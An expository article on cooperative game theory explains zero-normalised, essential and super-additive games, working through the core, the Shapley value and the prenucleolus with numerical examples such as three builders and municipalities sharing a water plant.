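# Zero-normalised, essential and super-additive games: what three standard assumptions of cooperative game theory guarantee

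## Games described by what each coalition can earn

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can gain by acting together and how they might divide the gain. Non-cooperative game theory models individual players' moves and information, and allows only self-enforcing agreements. Cooperative theorists leave out the moves and assume that the members of a group can make binding agreements. They start from a list of what every possible group could obtain and work out what each player will get, or ought to get. Serrano (2007) explains in *Cooperative Games* that theorists leave out so much because non-cooperative predictions can depend heavily on small details of the interaction, and a more abstract model may yield conclusions that do not.

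John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) introduced the model in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first for games in which the players' gains and losses cancel out and then for games in general. Later writers often add some or all of three assumptions, that the game is zero-normalised, essential and super-additive. Each is a condition on the numbers that describe the game.

### Players, coalitions and worths

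Let N = {1, 2, …, n} be the set of players. A coalition is any subset S of N, and N itself is the grand coalition. The characteristic function v assigns each coalition a number v(S), with v(∅) = 0. Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013), in *Coalitional games with transferable utility*, define this number, the coalition's worth, as the most that its members can generate through cooperation. Player i's stand-alone worth, v({i}), is what the player earns alone. A three-player game takes seven numbers to describe, one for each non-empty coalition, and a ten-player game takes 1,023.

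In *Games in Coalitional Form*, Kalai (2007) describes three municipalities, E, W and S, that each need a water purification plant. Separate plants would cost them 20, 30 and 50 million dollars respectively. A joint plant would cost 40 million for E and W, 60 million for E and S, 80 million for W and S, and 80 million for all three. If a coalition's worth is the money it saves by building jointly, then E and W together are worth 10 million, E and S 10 million, W and S nothing, and all three 20 million. Deciding how much each municipality should pay for the plant they all share then means deciding how to divide the 20 million dollars saved.

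When players' strategies affect one another, a coalition's worth is less obvious because its earnings depend on what everyone else does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the coalition S as one player and all the outsiders as a single opponent who tries to minimise S's total earnings. They defined v(S) as the largest expected total that S can guarantee against that opponent. This is a cautious figure because outsiders may have to reduce their own earnings to reduce those of S.

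The worth v(S) is one fixed number, however the modeller arrives at it. Serrano points out that the model therefore assumes outsiders cannot stop a coalition from getting its worth. This is reasonable for the water plants but doubtful for, say, firms in one market, where two firms that merge may earn more or less depending on whether their rivals also merge. For such cases, Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), in *Cooperative games with uncertainty*, mention a richer model, games in partition function form, in which a coalition's worth depends on how the remaining players group themselves. They also survey models in which the worth is random.

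For a worked example, suppose that three builders can take jobs alone or in teams. Their earnings, in some unit of money, are as follows, with v(12) as shorthand for v({1,2}):

v(1) = 10, v(2) = 20, v(3) = 30

v(12) = 42, v(13) = 64, v(23) = 68

v(N) = 96

### What transferable utility assumes about money

One number can describe a coalition only if its members can split that amount however they like, an assumption called transferable utility. Players 1 and 2, who earn 42 together, can take 21 each, or 12 and 30, or any other pair of payoffs with that total. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, show that this assumption has two separate parts, one about what players want and one about what the rules let them do.

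The part about wants concerns the form of each player's utility. Let x be an outcome, such as a bundle of goods or a choice of policy, and let m be the money that player i gains or loses on top of it. The assumption is that

Uᵢ(x, m) = uᵢ(x) + m.

An extra unit of money is then worth the same to the player whatever the outcome and however much money the player already has. Player i would therefore pay uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) to have x instead of y, whether rich or poor. Economists say such a player has no income effects. Few people meet this condition over their whole range of possible wealth, but Kaneko and Wooders defend it as an approximation when the payments in the game are small compared with the players' incomes. Small payments also make it reasonable to assume that players have the cash a division requires them to pay. If outcomes are risky, the players must also be risk-neutral, meaning that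 they value an even chance of two sums of money the same as the average of the two for certain.

The rules must also permit side payments, which are transfers of money between players in addition to whatever the outcome itself gives them. Kaneko and Wooders illustrate this with three voters who choose between x and y by majority. Voters 1 and 2 each value x at 10 and y at nothing, while voter 3 values x at nothing and y at 15. If the voters may pay one another, they can choose x, which is worth 20 in total, and divide the 20 however they like. For instance, voters 1 and 2 could each give 5 to voter 3, which results in (5, 5, 10). If the law forbids payments for votes, only (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15) are possible. The voters' preferences are the same in both cases, but v(N) = 20 fairly describes only the case with payments.

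Under transferable utility, players can transfer money, or some other medium that they all value in the same additive way, and v(S) is only the limit of the payoffs that coalition S can reach through these transfers. The name is a little unfortunate because it suggests that satisfaction itself passes between players and that somebody must compare their satisfaction to add it up. Kaneko and Wooders reject both readings. Where no such medium of transfer exists, theorists replace v(S) with the set of payoff combinations open to the coalition.

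### Dividing the total

A payoff vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ) lists what each player receives. Write x(S) for the sum of the payoffs of the members of S. An imputation is a payoff vector with

x(N) = v(N) and xᵢ ≥ v({i}) for every player i.

In an imputation, the players divide exactly what the grand coalition earns, and each gets at least what they could earn alone. For the three builders, an imputation is any division of 96 that gives them at least 10, 20 and 30 respectively, such as the equal split (32, 32, 32).

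Players 2 and 3 have grounds for complaint about the equal split all the same. It gives them 64 between them, and they could earn 68 as a pair and take 34 each. The core is the set of divisions that leave no coalition with a complaint of this kind:

x(N) = v(N) and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The economist Francis Edgeworth described the core in 1881, calling it "final settlements", and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in the 1950s. In the builders' game, the core conditions limit each player's payoff. Players 2 and 3 must together get at least 68 of the 96, so player 1 can get at most 28. The same subtraction limits player 2 to 32 and player 3 to 54. Every division of the 96 that stays within these limits and gives each player at least their stand-alone worth is in the core, so the players have a good deal of room to bargain.

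Other games have an empty core. When the three voters may pay one another, for example, some pair can do better than any division the voters agree on. Voters 1 and 2 form a majority worth 20, so a core division would have to give them the entire 20 and voter 3 nothing. But voter 3 can form a majority worth 15 with either of them, so voters 1 and 2 would each need at least 15, which adds up to more than the 20 available.

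A different approach starts from what each player brings. The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not yet include i is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

the amount by which the coalition's worth rises when i joins. It depends on who is already there. Player 1 adds 10 to the empty coalition, 22 to player 2, 34 to player 3, and 28 to players 2 and 3 together.

The Shapley value averages these contributions. Player i receives

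φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without player i, the empty one included, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction looks forbidding but has a simple meaning. Imagine that the players enter a room one at a time, in random order, and that each receives on entry whatever they add to the worth of those already inside. The fraction is the probability that player i finds exactly the members of S in the room, so the formula gives the player's average pay. Three players can arrive in six orders:

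| Order of arrival | Player 1 adds | Player 2 adds | Player 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 32 | 54 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 32 | 54 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 22 | 20 | 54 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 28 | 20 | 48 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 34 | 32 | 30 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 28 | 38 | 30 |
| Average | 22 | 29 | 45 |

Each row adds up to 96 because the players' contributions together raise the value from 0 to v(N). The averages therefore also add up to 96, and the Shapley value of the game is (22, 29, 45).

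This division is in the core. Each player gets more than their stand-alone worth. Players 1 and 2 together receive 51 against the 42 they could earn as a pair, players 1 and 3 receive 67 against 64, and players 2 and 3 receive 74 against 68. The Shapley value is not always in the core. The voters' game has a Shapley value, as every game does, but its core is empty.

The arrival story is a way to compute the value. To justify the value, Lloyd Shapley argued in *A value for n-person games* (1953) that it is the only rule that meets a short list of requirements. Serrano's version has four. The payoffs must add up to v(N). Two players who contribute the same to every coalition must receive the same payoff, and a player who contributes nothing to any coalition must receive nothing. The payoffs in the sum of two games must be the sums of the payoffs in each. Serrano accordingly treats the Shapley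 value as a recommendation about fair division, and the core as a prediction about which agreements will survive when any group is free to leave. Maschler and colleagues make a similar distinction: a rule that gives a single division suits a judge or arbitrator, while a set of divisions may indicate which outcomes are more likely than others.

### Three assumptions about the characteristic function

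So far the only restriction on v is that the empty coalition earns nothing. Worths may be negative, and a large coalition may earn less than a small one. The three standard assumptions are these:

- A game is zero-normalised if every player's stand-alone worth is 0.
- A game is essential if v(N) is greater than the sum of the stand-alone worths.
- A game is super-additive if two coalitions with no member in common never earn less in total by merging than they earn apart.

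Zero-normalisation sets the point from which the players count their gains. Essentiality means that the players can earn more together than the total they could earn separately. Super-additivity rules out games in which a merger of two groups destroys value. The builders' game is essential, because 96 is more than 10 + 20 + 30, and super-additive, but not zero-normalised.

Authors differ in how openly they make these assumptions. Kaneko and Wooders include super-additivity in the definition of a game. Kalai starts with a general definition, then sets every stand-alone worth to zero and assumes super-additivity before discussing the core and the Shapley value. Grabisch and Lorenzini define a game as any v with v(∅) = 0 and treat super-additivity as a property that only some games have. A theorem about "every game" can therefore cover far fewer games in one text than in another.

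## Zero-normalisation: measuring every coalition's gain over what its members earn alone

A game either is or is not essential, and the same goes for super-additivity, but anyone can make a game zero-normalised by subtraction. From each coalition's worth, subtract what its members would earn alone:

v₀(S) = v(S) − Σ v({i}), where the sum runs over the members i of S.

Theorists call the new game v₀ the zero-normalisation of v, as in *Construction of Compromise Values for Cooperative Games* (2025). In v₀ every player alone has worth 0, and the worth of a larger coalition is its gain from cooperation. Builders 1 and 2 earn 42 together but would earn 30 separately, so v₀(12) = 12. The same subtraction gives v₀(13) = 24, v₀(23) = 18 and v₀(N) = 36. Builders 1 and 3 gain the most of any pair by cooperating, although builders 2 and 3 earn the most in total.

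We can recover v from v₀ by adding back the stand-alone worths of each coalition's members. Kroupa (2019), in *On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games*, puts this in terms of additive games, in which every coalition earns exactly the sum of its members' stand-alone worths. Every game is the sum of a zero-normalised game and an additive game. This split is unique because the zero-normalised part gives each player alone zero, so the additive part must contain all the stand-alone worths, leaving v₀ as the zero-normalised part.

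### Changes of unit and fixed payments

Zero-normalisation is one case of a more general operation. Two games v and v′ are strategically equivalent if there are a positive number c and fixed payments a₁, …, aₙ such that, for every coalition S,

v′(S) = c·v(S) + a(S),

where a(S) is the sum of the payments to the members of S. The number c changes the unit, and a negative payment is a fee. To zero-normalise a game, set c = 1 and charge each player a fee equal to their stand-alone worth.

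Luce and Raiffa (1954), in *A Survey of the Theory of Games*, argued that neither change should affect how rational players bargain. Converting dollars to cents makes no difference. A payment a player receives or makes before the game shouldn't matter either, because it is the same whichever coalition the player joins. The argument about payments relies on transferable utility, because a real person who has just received a million may bargain less hard over the next 12.

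The definition of strategic equivalence could still be too narrow, if games that don't meet it also put their players in the same position. Luce and Raiffa answered this worry with a result about domination, the relation on which von Neumann and Morgenstern built their theory of solutions. An imputation y dominates an imputation x if every member of some coalition receives more in y than in x, and their payoffs in y add up to no more than the coalition's worth. When two games are strategically equivalent, their imputations correspond one to one, and so do the dominations between them. J. C. C. McKinsey proved the converse for zero-sum games, in which the players' gains and losses cancel out, in *Isomorphism of games, and strategic equivalence*. The definition therefore covers every pair of zero-sum games whose imputations and dominations correspond in this way.

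### Two standard forms

After the subtraction, the modeller can still choose the unit. If the game is essential, v₀(N) is positive, and dividing every worth by it gives the grand coalition a worth of 1. The rescaled game is called the (0,1) form of the original. In the builders' game, this means dividing every worth by 36.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern used a different standard, which they called the reduced form, in which each player alone has worth −1 and the grand coalition has worth 0. This suits the zero-sum games they began with, because the grand coalition's worth in those games is already 0. Multiplying each coalition's worth by n and then subtracting the number of players in the coalition converts the (0,1) form to the reduced form.

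| Coalition | v | v₀ | (0,1) form | Reduced form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 12 | 42 | 12 | 1/3 | −1 |
| 13 | 64 | 24 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 23 | 68 | 18 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| N | 96 | 36 | 1 | 0 |

An essential game has only one (0,1) form. If two strategically equivalent games are both in this form, every player's stand-alone worth is 0 in both, so the fixed payments that turn one game into the other must all be 0. The grand coalition is worth 1 in both, so the scale factor c must be 1, and the games are identical. Two essential games are therefore strategically equivalent exactly when they have the same (0,1) form.

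Imputations also become simpler. In the (0,1) form, an imputation is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so it is a probability distribution over the players. Luce and Raiffa suggested treating the whole problem of division as a search for a probability distribution that approximates the worths in the (0,1) form, which measure the strength of each coalition. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a good approximation.

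### Fewer numbers, and one game for three players

A game with n players takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to describe. Zero-normalisation fixes n of them and the choice of unit fixes one more, so 2ⁿ − n − 2 remain. With two players none remain, so every essential game is equivalent to dividing 1 between two people who get nothing unless they agree. With three players, seven numbers fall to three. With ten players, 1,023 fall only to 1,012, so for larger games the main benefit is simpler formulas.

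The saving is largest, relative to what was there, in constant-sum games. In such a game, every coalition and the players outside it earn the same total between them:

v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N) for every coalition S.

Suppose that the three builders now compete for a fixed 96 worth of work. Their stand-alone worths are still 10, 20 and 30, but any two of them can earn everything that the third does not, so v(12) = 66, v(13) = 76 and v(23) = 86. Subtracting the stand-alone worths leaves each pair with a gain of 36, as much as all three builders gain together. In the (0,1) form every pair therefore has worth 1. This is the majority game, in which any two players can take everything and a player alone gets nothing. The pairs that include builder 3 are worth more only because builder 3 earns more alone, so builder 3 has no more power than the others over how the 36 is divided.

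Every essential constant-sum game with three players is strategically equivalent to the majority game. Its (0,1) form is also constant-sum, because the fixed payments to a coalition and to the outsiders add up to the payments to everyone. A pair is therefore worth 1 minus the worth of the remaining player alone, which is 1 − 0 = 1. This determines the worth of every coalition, so all these games have the same (0,1) form as the majority game.

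With four players, this reasoning gives every group of three a worth of 1. The worths of opposing pairs, such as 12 and 34, must add up to 1, so only three of the six pairs' worths can be chosen freely. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could therefore picture the games as the points of a cube.

### Properties that carry over

Let v′ be any game strategically equivalent to v, with unit c and payments a as above. If S and T have no member in common, the payments to S ∪ T are the payments to S plus those to T. They cancel out when one compares a merged coalition with its parts:

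v′(S ∪ T) − v′(S) − v′(T) = c·[v(S ∪ T) − v(S) − v(T)].

Since c is positive, a merger that loses nothing in v loses nothing in v′. Super-additivity therefore carries over in both directions. So does essentiality, by the same cancellation:

v′(N) − Σ v′({i}) = c·[v(N) − Σ v({i})].

A game is convex if a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows. Player i's marginal contribution to any coalition in v′ is c times the contribution in v, plus aᵢ. Since aᵢ is the same for every coalition, v′ is convex if v is.

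For the core, take a division x of v(N) and let each player's payoff change in step with the game, so that x′ᵢ = c·xᵢ + aᵢ. Then

x′(S) − v′(S) = c·[x(S) − v(S)] for every coalition S.

A coalition has a complaint about x′ exactly when it has one about x. The core of v′ is therefore the core of v, rescaled and shifted by the payments, so if one core is empty, the other is too. In the original game, the core caps the builders' payoffs at 28, 32 and 54. In v₀ the caps are 18, 12 and 24, which are the original caps minus what each builder earns alone.

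### Monotonicity and positive worths do not carry over

A game is monotonic if a coalition's worth never falls when players join it. Even in a monotonic game, a coalition can earn less than its members earn separately. Suppose that two players earn 10 and 20 alone and 25 together. The game is monotonic and all its worths are positive, but the pair earns 5 less than the two players earn separately. The game's zero-normalisation therefore has worths 0, 0 and −5, and is not monotonic.

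Fixed payments can also make any game monotonic. Paying every player the same constant k raises every marginal contribution by k. A game with finitely many players has finitely many marginal contributions, so a large enough k makes them all zero or more. Adding players one at a time then never lowers a coalition's worth. In the example, k = 5 turns the worths 0, 0 and −5 into 5, 5 and 5. The new game is monotonic, but the two players still earn 5 less together than they would alone.

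Monotonicity alone therefore implies little about the gains from cooperation. It becomes informative when applied to v₀. This condition, called zero-monotonicity, requires each new player to add at least their stand-alone worth.

### When normalising is "without loss of generality"

Authors often announce that they will zero-normalise a game "without loss of generality", meaning that their conclusions will hold for other games too. For a rule φ that divides v(N) among the players, this is safe if the rule is covariant:

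φᵢ(v′) = c·φᵢ(v) + aᵢ for every player i.

One can then solve the normalised game, convert the answer to the original unit and give each player their stand-alone worth back.

The Shapley value is covariant because it is an average of marginal contributions. Each of player i's contributions is multiplied by c and then rises by aᵢ, so their average changes in the same way. In v₀ the builders' Shapley value is (12, 9, 15). Adding back the 10, 20 and 30 they earn alone gives (22, 29, 45), the Shapley value of the original game.

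Another covariant rule, the prenucleolus, is based on each coalition's excess, v(S) − x(S), the amount by which its share of a division falls short of what it could earn by itself. The prenucleolus is the division of v(N) that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Strategic equivalence multiplies every excess by c, so their order stays the same. For the builders, the prenucleolus is (22, 26, 48), which gives each pair 6 more than it could earn by itself. In v₀ it is (12, 6, 18).

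The core shifts with the game as well, so theorists can prove results about the core using normalised games. For example, *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (Bludov, 2026) proves Herbert Scarf's theorem on non-empty cores for games without transferable utility in which a player alone can get at most 0.

Even when a solution is covariant, a formula written for zero-normalised games may be wrong for other games. In *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (1974), Aumann and Dreze use the condition xᵢ ≥ v({i}) in one definition and xᵢ ≥ 0 in another, and warn that the two are equivalent only in zero-normalised games. They state their theorems on the core and the nucleolus, a close relative of the prenucleolus, for such games. In the builders' original game, the division (0, 30, 66) satisfies xᵢ ≥ 0 but not xᵢ ≥ v({i}), because builder 1 gets nothing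 and could earn 10 alone.

Equal division is not covariant, because it spreads fixed payments over the whole group. In the original game it gives each builder a third of 96, which is 32. In v₀ it gives each a third of 36, which is 12, and adding back the stand-alone worths produces (22, 32, 42) instead of (32, 32, 32). If builder 2 receives an extra 30 unrelated to the joint work, a covariant rule raises builder 2's payoff by 30, whereas equal division raises everyone's payoff by 10.

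The division (22, 32, 42) comes from a different rule, which gives each player their stand-alone worth plus an equal share of the surplus:

v({i}) + [v(N) − Σ v({k})] / n.

*Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2025) calls this rule the centre of the imputation set value. The builders' imputations form a triangle, and at each corner one builder takes the entire surplus of 36. The division (22, 32, 42) is the average of the three corners. The rule is covariant.

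Funaki and colleagues mainly study proportional division, which divides v(N) in proportion to the stand-alone worths. The builders would get 16, 32 and 48. The rule is undefined in a zero-normalised game because it would require dividing by zero. Normalising is therefore not "without loss of generality" for this rule, since it removes the stand-alone worths used to calculate the shares.

| Rule | Applied to v | Applied to v₀, with stand-alone worths added back |
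|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | (22, 29, 45) | (22, 29, 45) |
| Prenucleolus | (22, 26, 48) | (22, 26, 48) |
| Equal division of v(N) | (32, 32, 32) | (22, 32, 42) |
| Proportional division | (16, 32, 48) | undefined |

More elaborate rules can also lack invariance under strategic equivalence. *Necessary players and values* (2024) calls this property "very desirable" but proposes a value without it. The value is efficient, symmetric and additive, and is motivated by how it treats necessary players, without whom every coalition earns zero. Once another player receives a fixed payment, that player has a positive worth alone, so the necessary player no longer meets this definition.

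### Should players first keep what they could earn alone?

Covariance also has a moral side. Under a covariant rule, each player keeps any fixed payment in full, whereas equal division shares everything equally, including what the players could have earned alone.

One argument for covariance is that the same problem can be written down in several ways, and it is hard to see why the choice between them should decide which division is fair. Housman (2001), in *Linear and symmetric allocation methods for partially defined cooperative games*, calls this property formulation independence. An accountant could describe the three municipalities' problem through the cost of their water plants or through the money they save by building jointly. If the municipalities divide the 80 million dollar cost of the joint plant equally, each pays about 26.7 million, which is more than the 20 million E's own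 plant would cost. If they divide the saving equally, they pay about 13.3, 23.3 and 43.3 million, each about 6.7 million less than for a separate plant.

Housman studied problems in which the worth of some coalitions is unknown. In these problems, formulation independence generally conflicts with a requirement that payoffs respond in the right direction to the players' known marginal contributions. Housman argued that formulation independence should take priority.

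Funaki and colleagues give a second reason to start from the stand-alone worths, because players can produce these independently and in many negotiations the parties secure their outside options first and bargain only over the rest. This reason does not by itself require covariance. Funaki and colleagues consider lowering v(N) by the sum of the stand-alone worths while keeping all other worths the same. For the builders, v(N) falls from 96 to 36, and proportional division now gives 6, 12 and 18. Each payoff has fallen by exactly the builder's stand-alone worth, as it would under a rule that pays out those worths first. Proportional division thus gives each builder the stand-alone worth and divides the surplus in proportion to those worths.

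The opposing argument is that what people can earn alone may be a poor guide to what they deserve. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) makes a related argument about players who contribute nothing to any coalition and so receive nothing under the Shapley value. On John Rawls's view of justice, however, the claims of the least advantaged should not depend on how much they produce, and others would base a claim on need, vulnerability or simple membership of the group. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues note that a rule giving nothing to those who contribute nothing would justify excluding unemployed people from social security. Someone who accepts these arguments has little reason to let the most productive players keep their stand-alone worths before the sharing begins.

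Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues study compromises that mix equal division with the Shapley value. An even mixture would give the builders 27, 30.5 and 38.5. But any mixture that includes some equal division still spreads part of a fixed payment over the group, so it is not covariant.

A stand-alone worth may also be a questionable baseline because of how the modeller derived it. Luce and Raiffa discuss a two-player game of McKinsey's in which only player 2 has a choice. Player 2 can either give player 1 10 and get nothing, or leave player 1 with nothing and lose 1,000. If a coalition's worth is what it can guarantee, each player has a stand-alone worth of 0 and together they have a worth of 10, so an equal division of the surplus gives them 5 each. Player 1's stand-alone worth is 0 only because player 2 could keep player 1 from getting the 10 by losing 1,000. The game is already zero-normalised,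 and the two players' positions are identical in its characteristic function.

Starting a fair division from stand-alone worths is easier to justify when players can really leave and earn those amounts alone. Municipality E can build its own plant, so it has good reason to refuse an equal share of the cost, whatever anyone thinks of its claim to the money. The members of a society that shares out its national income mostly have no such option, so their stand-alone worths are hypothetical, and it is much less clear why a fair division should start from them.

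## Essentiality: whether there is anything to gain by cooperating

The surplus of a game is what the players earn all together minus what they would earn separately:

v(N) − Σ v({i}).

The surplus equals the grand coalition's worth after zero-normalisation, which is 36 for the three builders. A game is essential if its surplus is positive and inessential if its surplus is zero.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced the distinction between essential and inessential games in their chapter on zero-sum games with three players. Every zero-sum game with two players is inessential, because one player's gain is the other's loss and so the two stand-alone worths add up to zero, which is also v(N).

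A surplus can also be negative, and authors differ in how they treat this case. *Coalitional Games* (Narahari, 2012) defines both terms only for super-additive games, whose surplus is never negative. *Check if game is essential* (Maerz and Staudacher) documents a software function that returns "true" if the surplus is positive and "false" otherwise. Anyone who gets "false" still needs to check whether the surplus is zero or negative, because the two cases are very different.

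### Many imputations, one or none

An imputation gives every player at least their stand-alone worth, so the players can only bargain over the surplus.

If the surplus is positive, the players can divide it among themselves in infinitely many ways. Each division gives an imputation when the players' shares are added to their stand-alone worths.

Now suppose the three builders could earn only 60 together. Builder 1 must get at least 10, builder 2 at least 20 and builder 3 at least 30. These minimum payoffs add up to 60, so (10, 20, 30) is the only imputation.

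The surplus is negative in an example of Narahari's, where players 1, 2 and 3 earn 10, 15 and 20 alone. Players 1 and 2 earn 20 as a pair, players 1 and 3 earn 30, players 2 and 3 earn 35, and all three earn 40. An imputation would have to give the players at least 45 in total, but they have only 40 to divide, so none exists.

Several well-known solutions are chosen from the imputations, and this game has none. The nucleolus differs from the prenucleolus only in that it must be an imputation. The kernel consists of imputations at which the players' claims against one another balance. A stable set, which von Neumann and Morgenstern called a solution, is a set of imputations that do not dominate one another, such that every imputation outside the set is dominated by one in it. The core is also empty because it contains only imputations.

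The Shapley value and the prenucleolus still exist, because neither has to give players their stand-alone worths. In Narahari's example both give (7.5, 12.5, 20). Player 3 adds 20 to every coalition and gets 20. Players 1 and 2 earn 5 less as a pair than they do apart, and each bears half of this loss. This is a reasonable way to share the loss if the players have to stay together, but players 1 and 2 would both do better alone if they were free to leave.

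### Why an inessential super-additive game leaves nothing to bargain over

If a game is inessential and also super-additive, then no coalition of any size gains from cooperating. To prove this, take any coalition S and build it up one player at a time. Under super-additivity no step loses anything, so

v(S) ≥ the sum of v({i}) over the members of S.

The same holds for the players outside S. Merging S with the outsiders loses nothing either, so

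v(N) ≥ v(S) + v(N∖S) ≥ v(S) + the sum of v({i}) over the players outside S.

Since the game is inessential, v(N) is the sum of all the stand-alone worths. Subtracting the outsiders' stand-alone worths from both sides leaves

v(S) ≤ the sum of v({i}) over the members of S.

The two inequalities together make v(S) exactly equal to what its members would earn alone. The game is therefore additive.

If the builders' game were super-additive and v(N) were 60, builders 1 and 2 could earn at most 30 as a pair. If they earned 31, adding builder 3's 30 would give 61, more than the 60 all three could earn together.

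In an additive game, every player's marginal contribution to every coalition is their stand-alone worth. The Shapley value therefore assigns each player that amount, and this division is also the nucleolus and the only one in the core. Zero-normalising the game makes every coalition's worth 0, so the game has no (0,1) form.

The result fails without super-additivity. Take three players with v(12) = 5 and every other worth equal to 0. The surplus is zero, so the game is inessential, and its only imputation is (0, 0, 0). Yet players 1 and 2 can leave and earn 5. The proof fails at the step that merges this pair with player 3, because the merger lowers their total worth from 5 to 0. The Shapley value is (5/6, 5/6, −5/3), with a negative value for player 3 because joining the pair can reduce its worth to 0.

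A zero surplus therefore means only that the players gain nothing by all cooperating at once. Some authors avoid the difficulty by calling a game inessential only if it is additive. Under that definition, the game with v(12) = 5 is neither essential nor inessential.

### What a positive surplus leaves open

Essentiality depends only on the worth of the grand coalition and the stand-alone worths, although the worths of the coalitions in between can determine how the players share the surplus. Narahari describes four versions of a game in which three players can divide 300 if certain players agree on the division. Version 1 requires all three to agree, and version 2 requires only players 1 and 2 to agree. In version 3, player 1 must agree with at least one of the others. In version 4, agreement between any two players is enough.

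| Version | Coalitions worth 300 | Core | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | every division with no negative payoff | (100, 100, 100) |
| 2 | 12, N | divisions that give player 3 nothing and the others no negative payoff | (150, 150, 0) |
| 3 | 12, 13, N | (300, 0, 0) only | (200, 50, 50) |
| 4 | 12, 13, 23, N | empty | (100, 100, 100) |

All four games have a surplus of 300 and the same imputations. John Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains over what they get without an agreement. It does not depend on what pairs of players can obtain, so it gives each player 100 in every version. Narahari finds this clearly reasonable in version 1 but not in version 2, where players 1 and 2 can decide the division without player 3 and would be expected to take 150 each.

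Version 4 also shows that an essential game can have an empty core. As *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) recalls, the core is non-empty exactly when the game is balanced. A game is balanced if the weighted total of the coalitions' worths is at most v(N) for all non-negative weights such that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. A weight of 1 on each single player gives only the condition that the surplus is not negative. A weight of 1/2 on each pair gives a total of 450 in version 4, which is more than v(N) = 300, so the game is not balanced.

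A game can have a positive surplus even when the grand coalition is not the best arrangement. *Cohesive efficiency in TU-games* (Béal, Casajus and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which three players own parts of a transport network. They earn 3, 0 and 2 alone and 6 together, so the game is essential. But players 2 and 3 can earn 4 as a pair while player 1 earns 3 alone, for a total of 7.

### Essential coalitions

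Theorists also call individual coalitions essential, in a different sense. A coalition S is essential if it has only one member or if it is worth more than its members can earn by splitting up in any way:

v(S) > Σ v(T) for every division of S into two or more separate groups T.

Béal and colleagues call such coalitions strictly active, which avoids confusion with essential games. In an essential game, the grand coalition earns more than the players would if they all worked alone. To be an essential coalition, it must also earn more than the players would if they split up in any other way, and in the transport example it does not. An inessential game can also contain an essential coalition, such as the pair worth 5 in the game above.

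In the water-plant game, the municipalities W and S save nothing by building a plant without E, so their pair is not essential. The core requires W and S to receive at least 0 between them, but this already follows from the requirement that each receive at least 0.

The same reasoning works for any coalition S that is not essential, because S can be split into smaller groups whose worths add up to at least v(S). A core division gives each of these groups at least its own worth, so it gives S at least v(S). If one of the groups is not essential, we can split it again, and this must end because single players always count as essential. The core therefore depends only on v(N) and the worths of the essential coalitions.

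Huberman (1978), in *The Nucleolus and the Essential Coalitions*, proved that the same worths determine the nucleolus if the core is not empty. The nucleolus is then in the core, where no coalition has a positive excess. If S is not essential, it can be split into groups that earn at least v(S) in total, so the excess of S is at most the sum of the groups' excesses. Since none of these is positive, their sum is no larger than any one of them. An upper limit on any group's excess therefore limits the excess of S too.

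Each round of the nucleolus calculation lowers the largest remaining excess as far as possible and then sets aside the coalitions whose excesses can no longer change. If the excess of S can still change, so can the excess of at least one of the groups that make up S, because their payoffs add up to the payoff of S. In the next round, the limit on that group's excess also limits the excess of S.

This result can greatly reduce the number of coalitions to consider. Dornai (2025), in *Characterisation sets for the prenucleolus*, gives the example of matching games, in which players earn money only in pairs and a larger coalition earns the most it can by pairing up its members. So only single players and pairs can be essential. With ten players, that leaves at most 55 of the 1,023 coalitions to consider, besides the grand coalition.

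The saving depends on the game. In one of the games that Liu, Xiao and colleagues study in *Matroid Packing Games* (2026), each player owns one link in a network, and a coalition earns 1 for every separate set of its links that connects the whole network. A coalition that can form two such sets earns just as much by splitting in two, and one with a link to spare loses nothing by dropping it. The essential coalitions are therefore the single players and the sets that connect the network with no link to spare. A large network can have a huge number of these sets, so Liu and colleagues had to reduce the conditions further to compute the nucleolus quickly.

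*Strongly Essential Coalitions and the Nucleolus of Peer Group Games* identifies a smaller class of coalitions that also determines the core and, if the core is not empty, the nucleolus.

### When the core is empty

Huberman's theorem does not cover games with an empty core. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London show that a matching game in which every pair earns 1 has an empty core whenever the number of players is odd.

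When the core is empty, the essential coalitions may not be enough to find the prenucleolus. In Dornai's three-player example, v(13) = 4, v(23) = −1, v(N) = 2 and all other worths are 0. The core is empty because players 1 and 3 can earn 4 without player 2. The prenucleolus is (2, −1, 1), so player 2 gets less than the 0 they would earn alone. The game is essential and has many imputations, but as Peters (2015) notes in *The Nucleolus*, the prenucleolus need not be one of them. The nucleolus, which must be an imputation, is (1, 0, 1).

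The only essential coalitions smaller than N are the single players and the pair 13. If we ignore the other two pairs, we get (1.5, −1, 1.5) instead of (2, −1, 1). The error comes from leaving out the pair 12. Player 2 has an excess of 1, so the pair's excess is 1 higher than player 1's, and a limit on player 1's excess no longer keeps the pair's excess within that limit.

In *TU-games with utilities*, Dornai and Pintér (2024) extend Huberman's theorem to such games. They apply an increasing function to each coalition's excess and adapt the definitions of the core and of essential coalitions to the transformed excesses. If the adapted core is not empty, the adapted essential coalitions determine the adapted prenucleolus.

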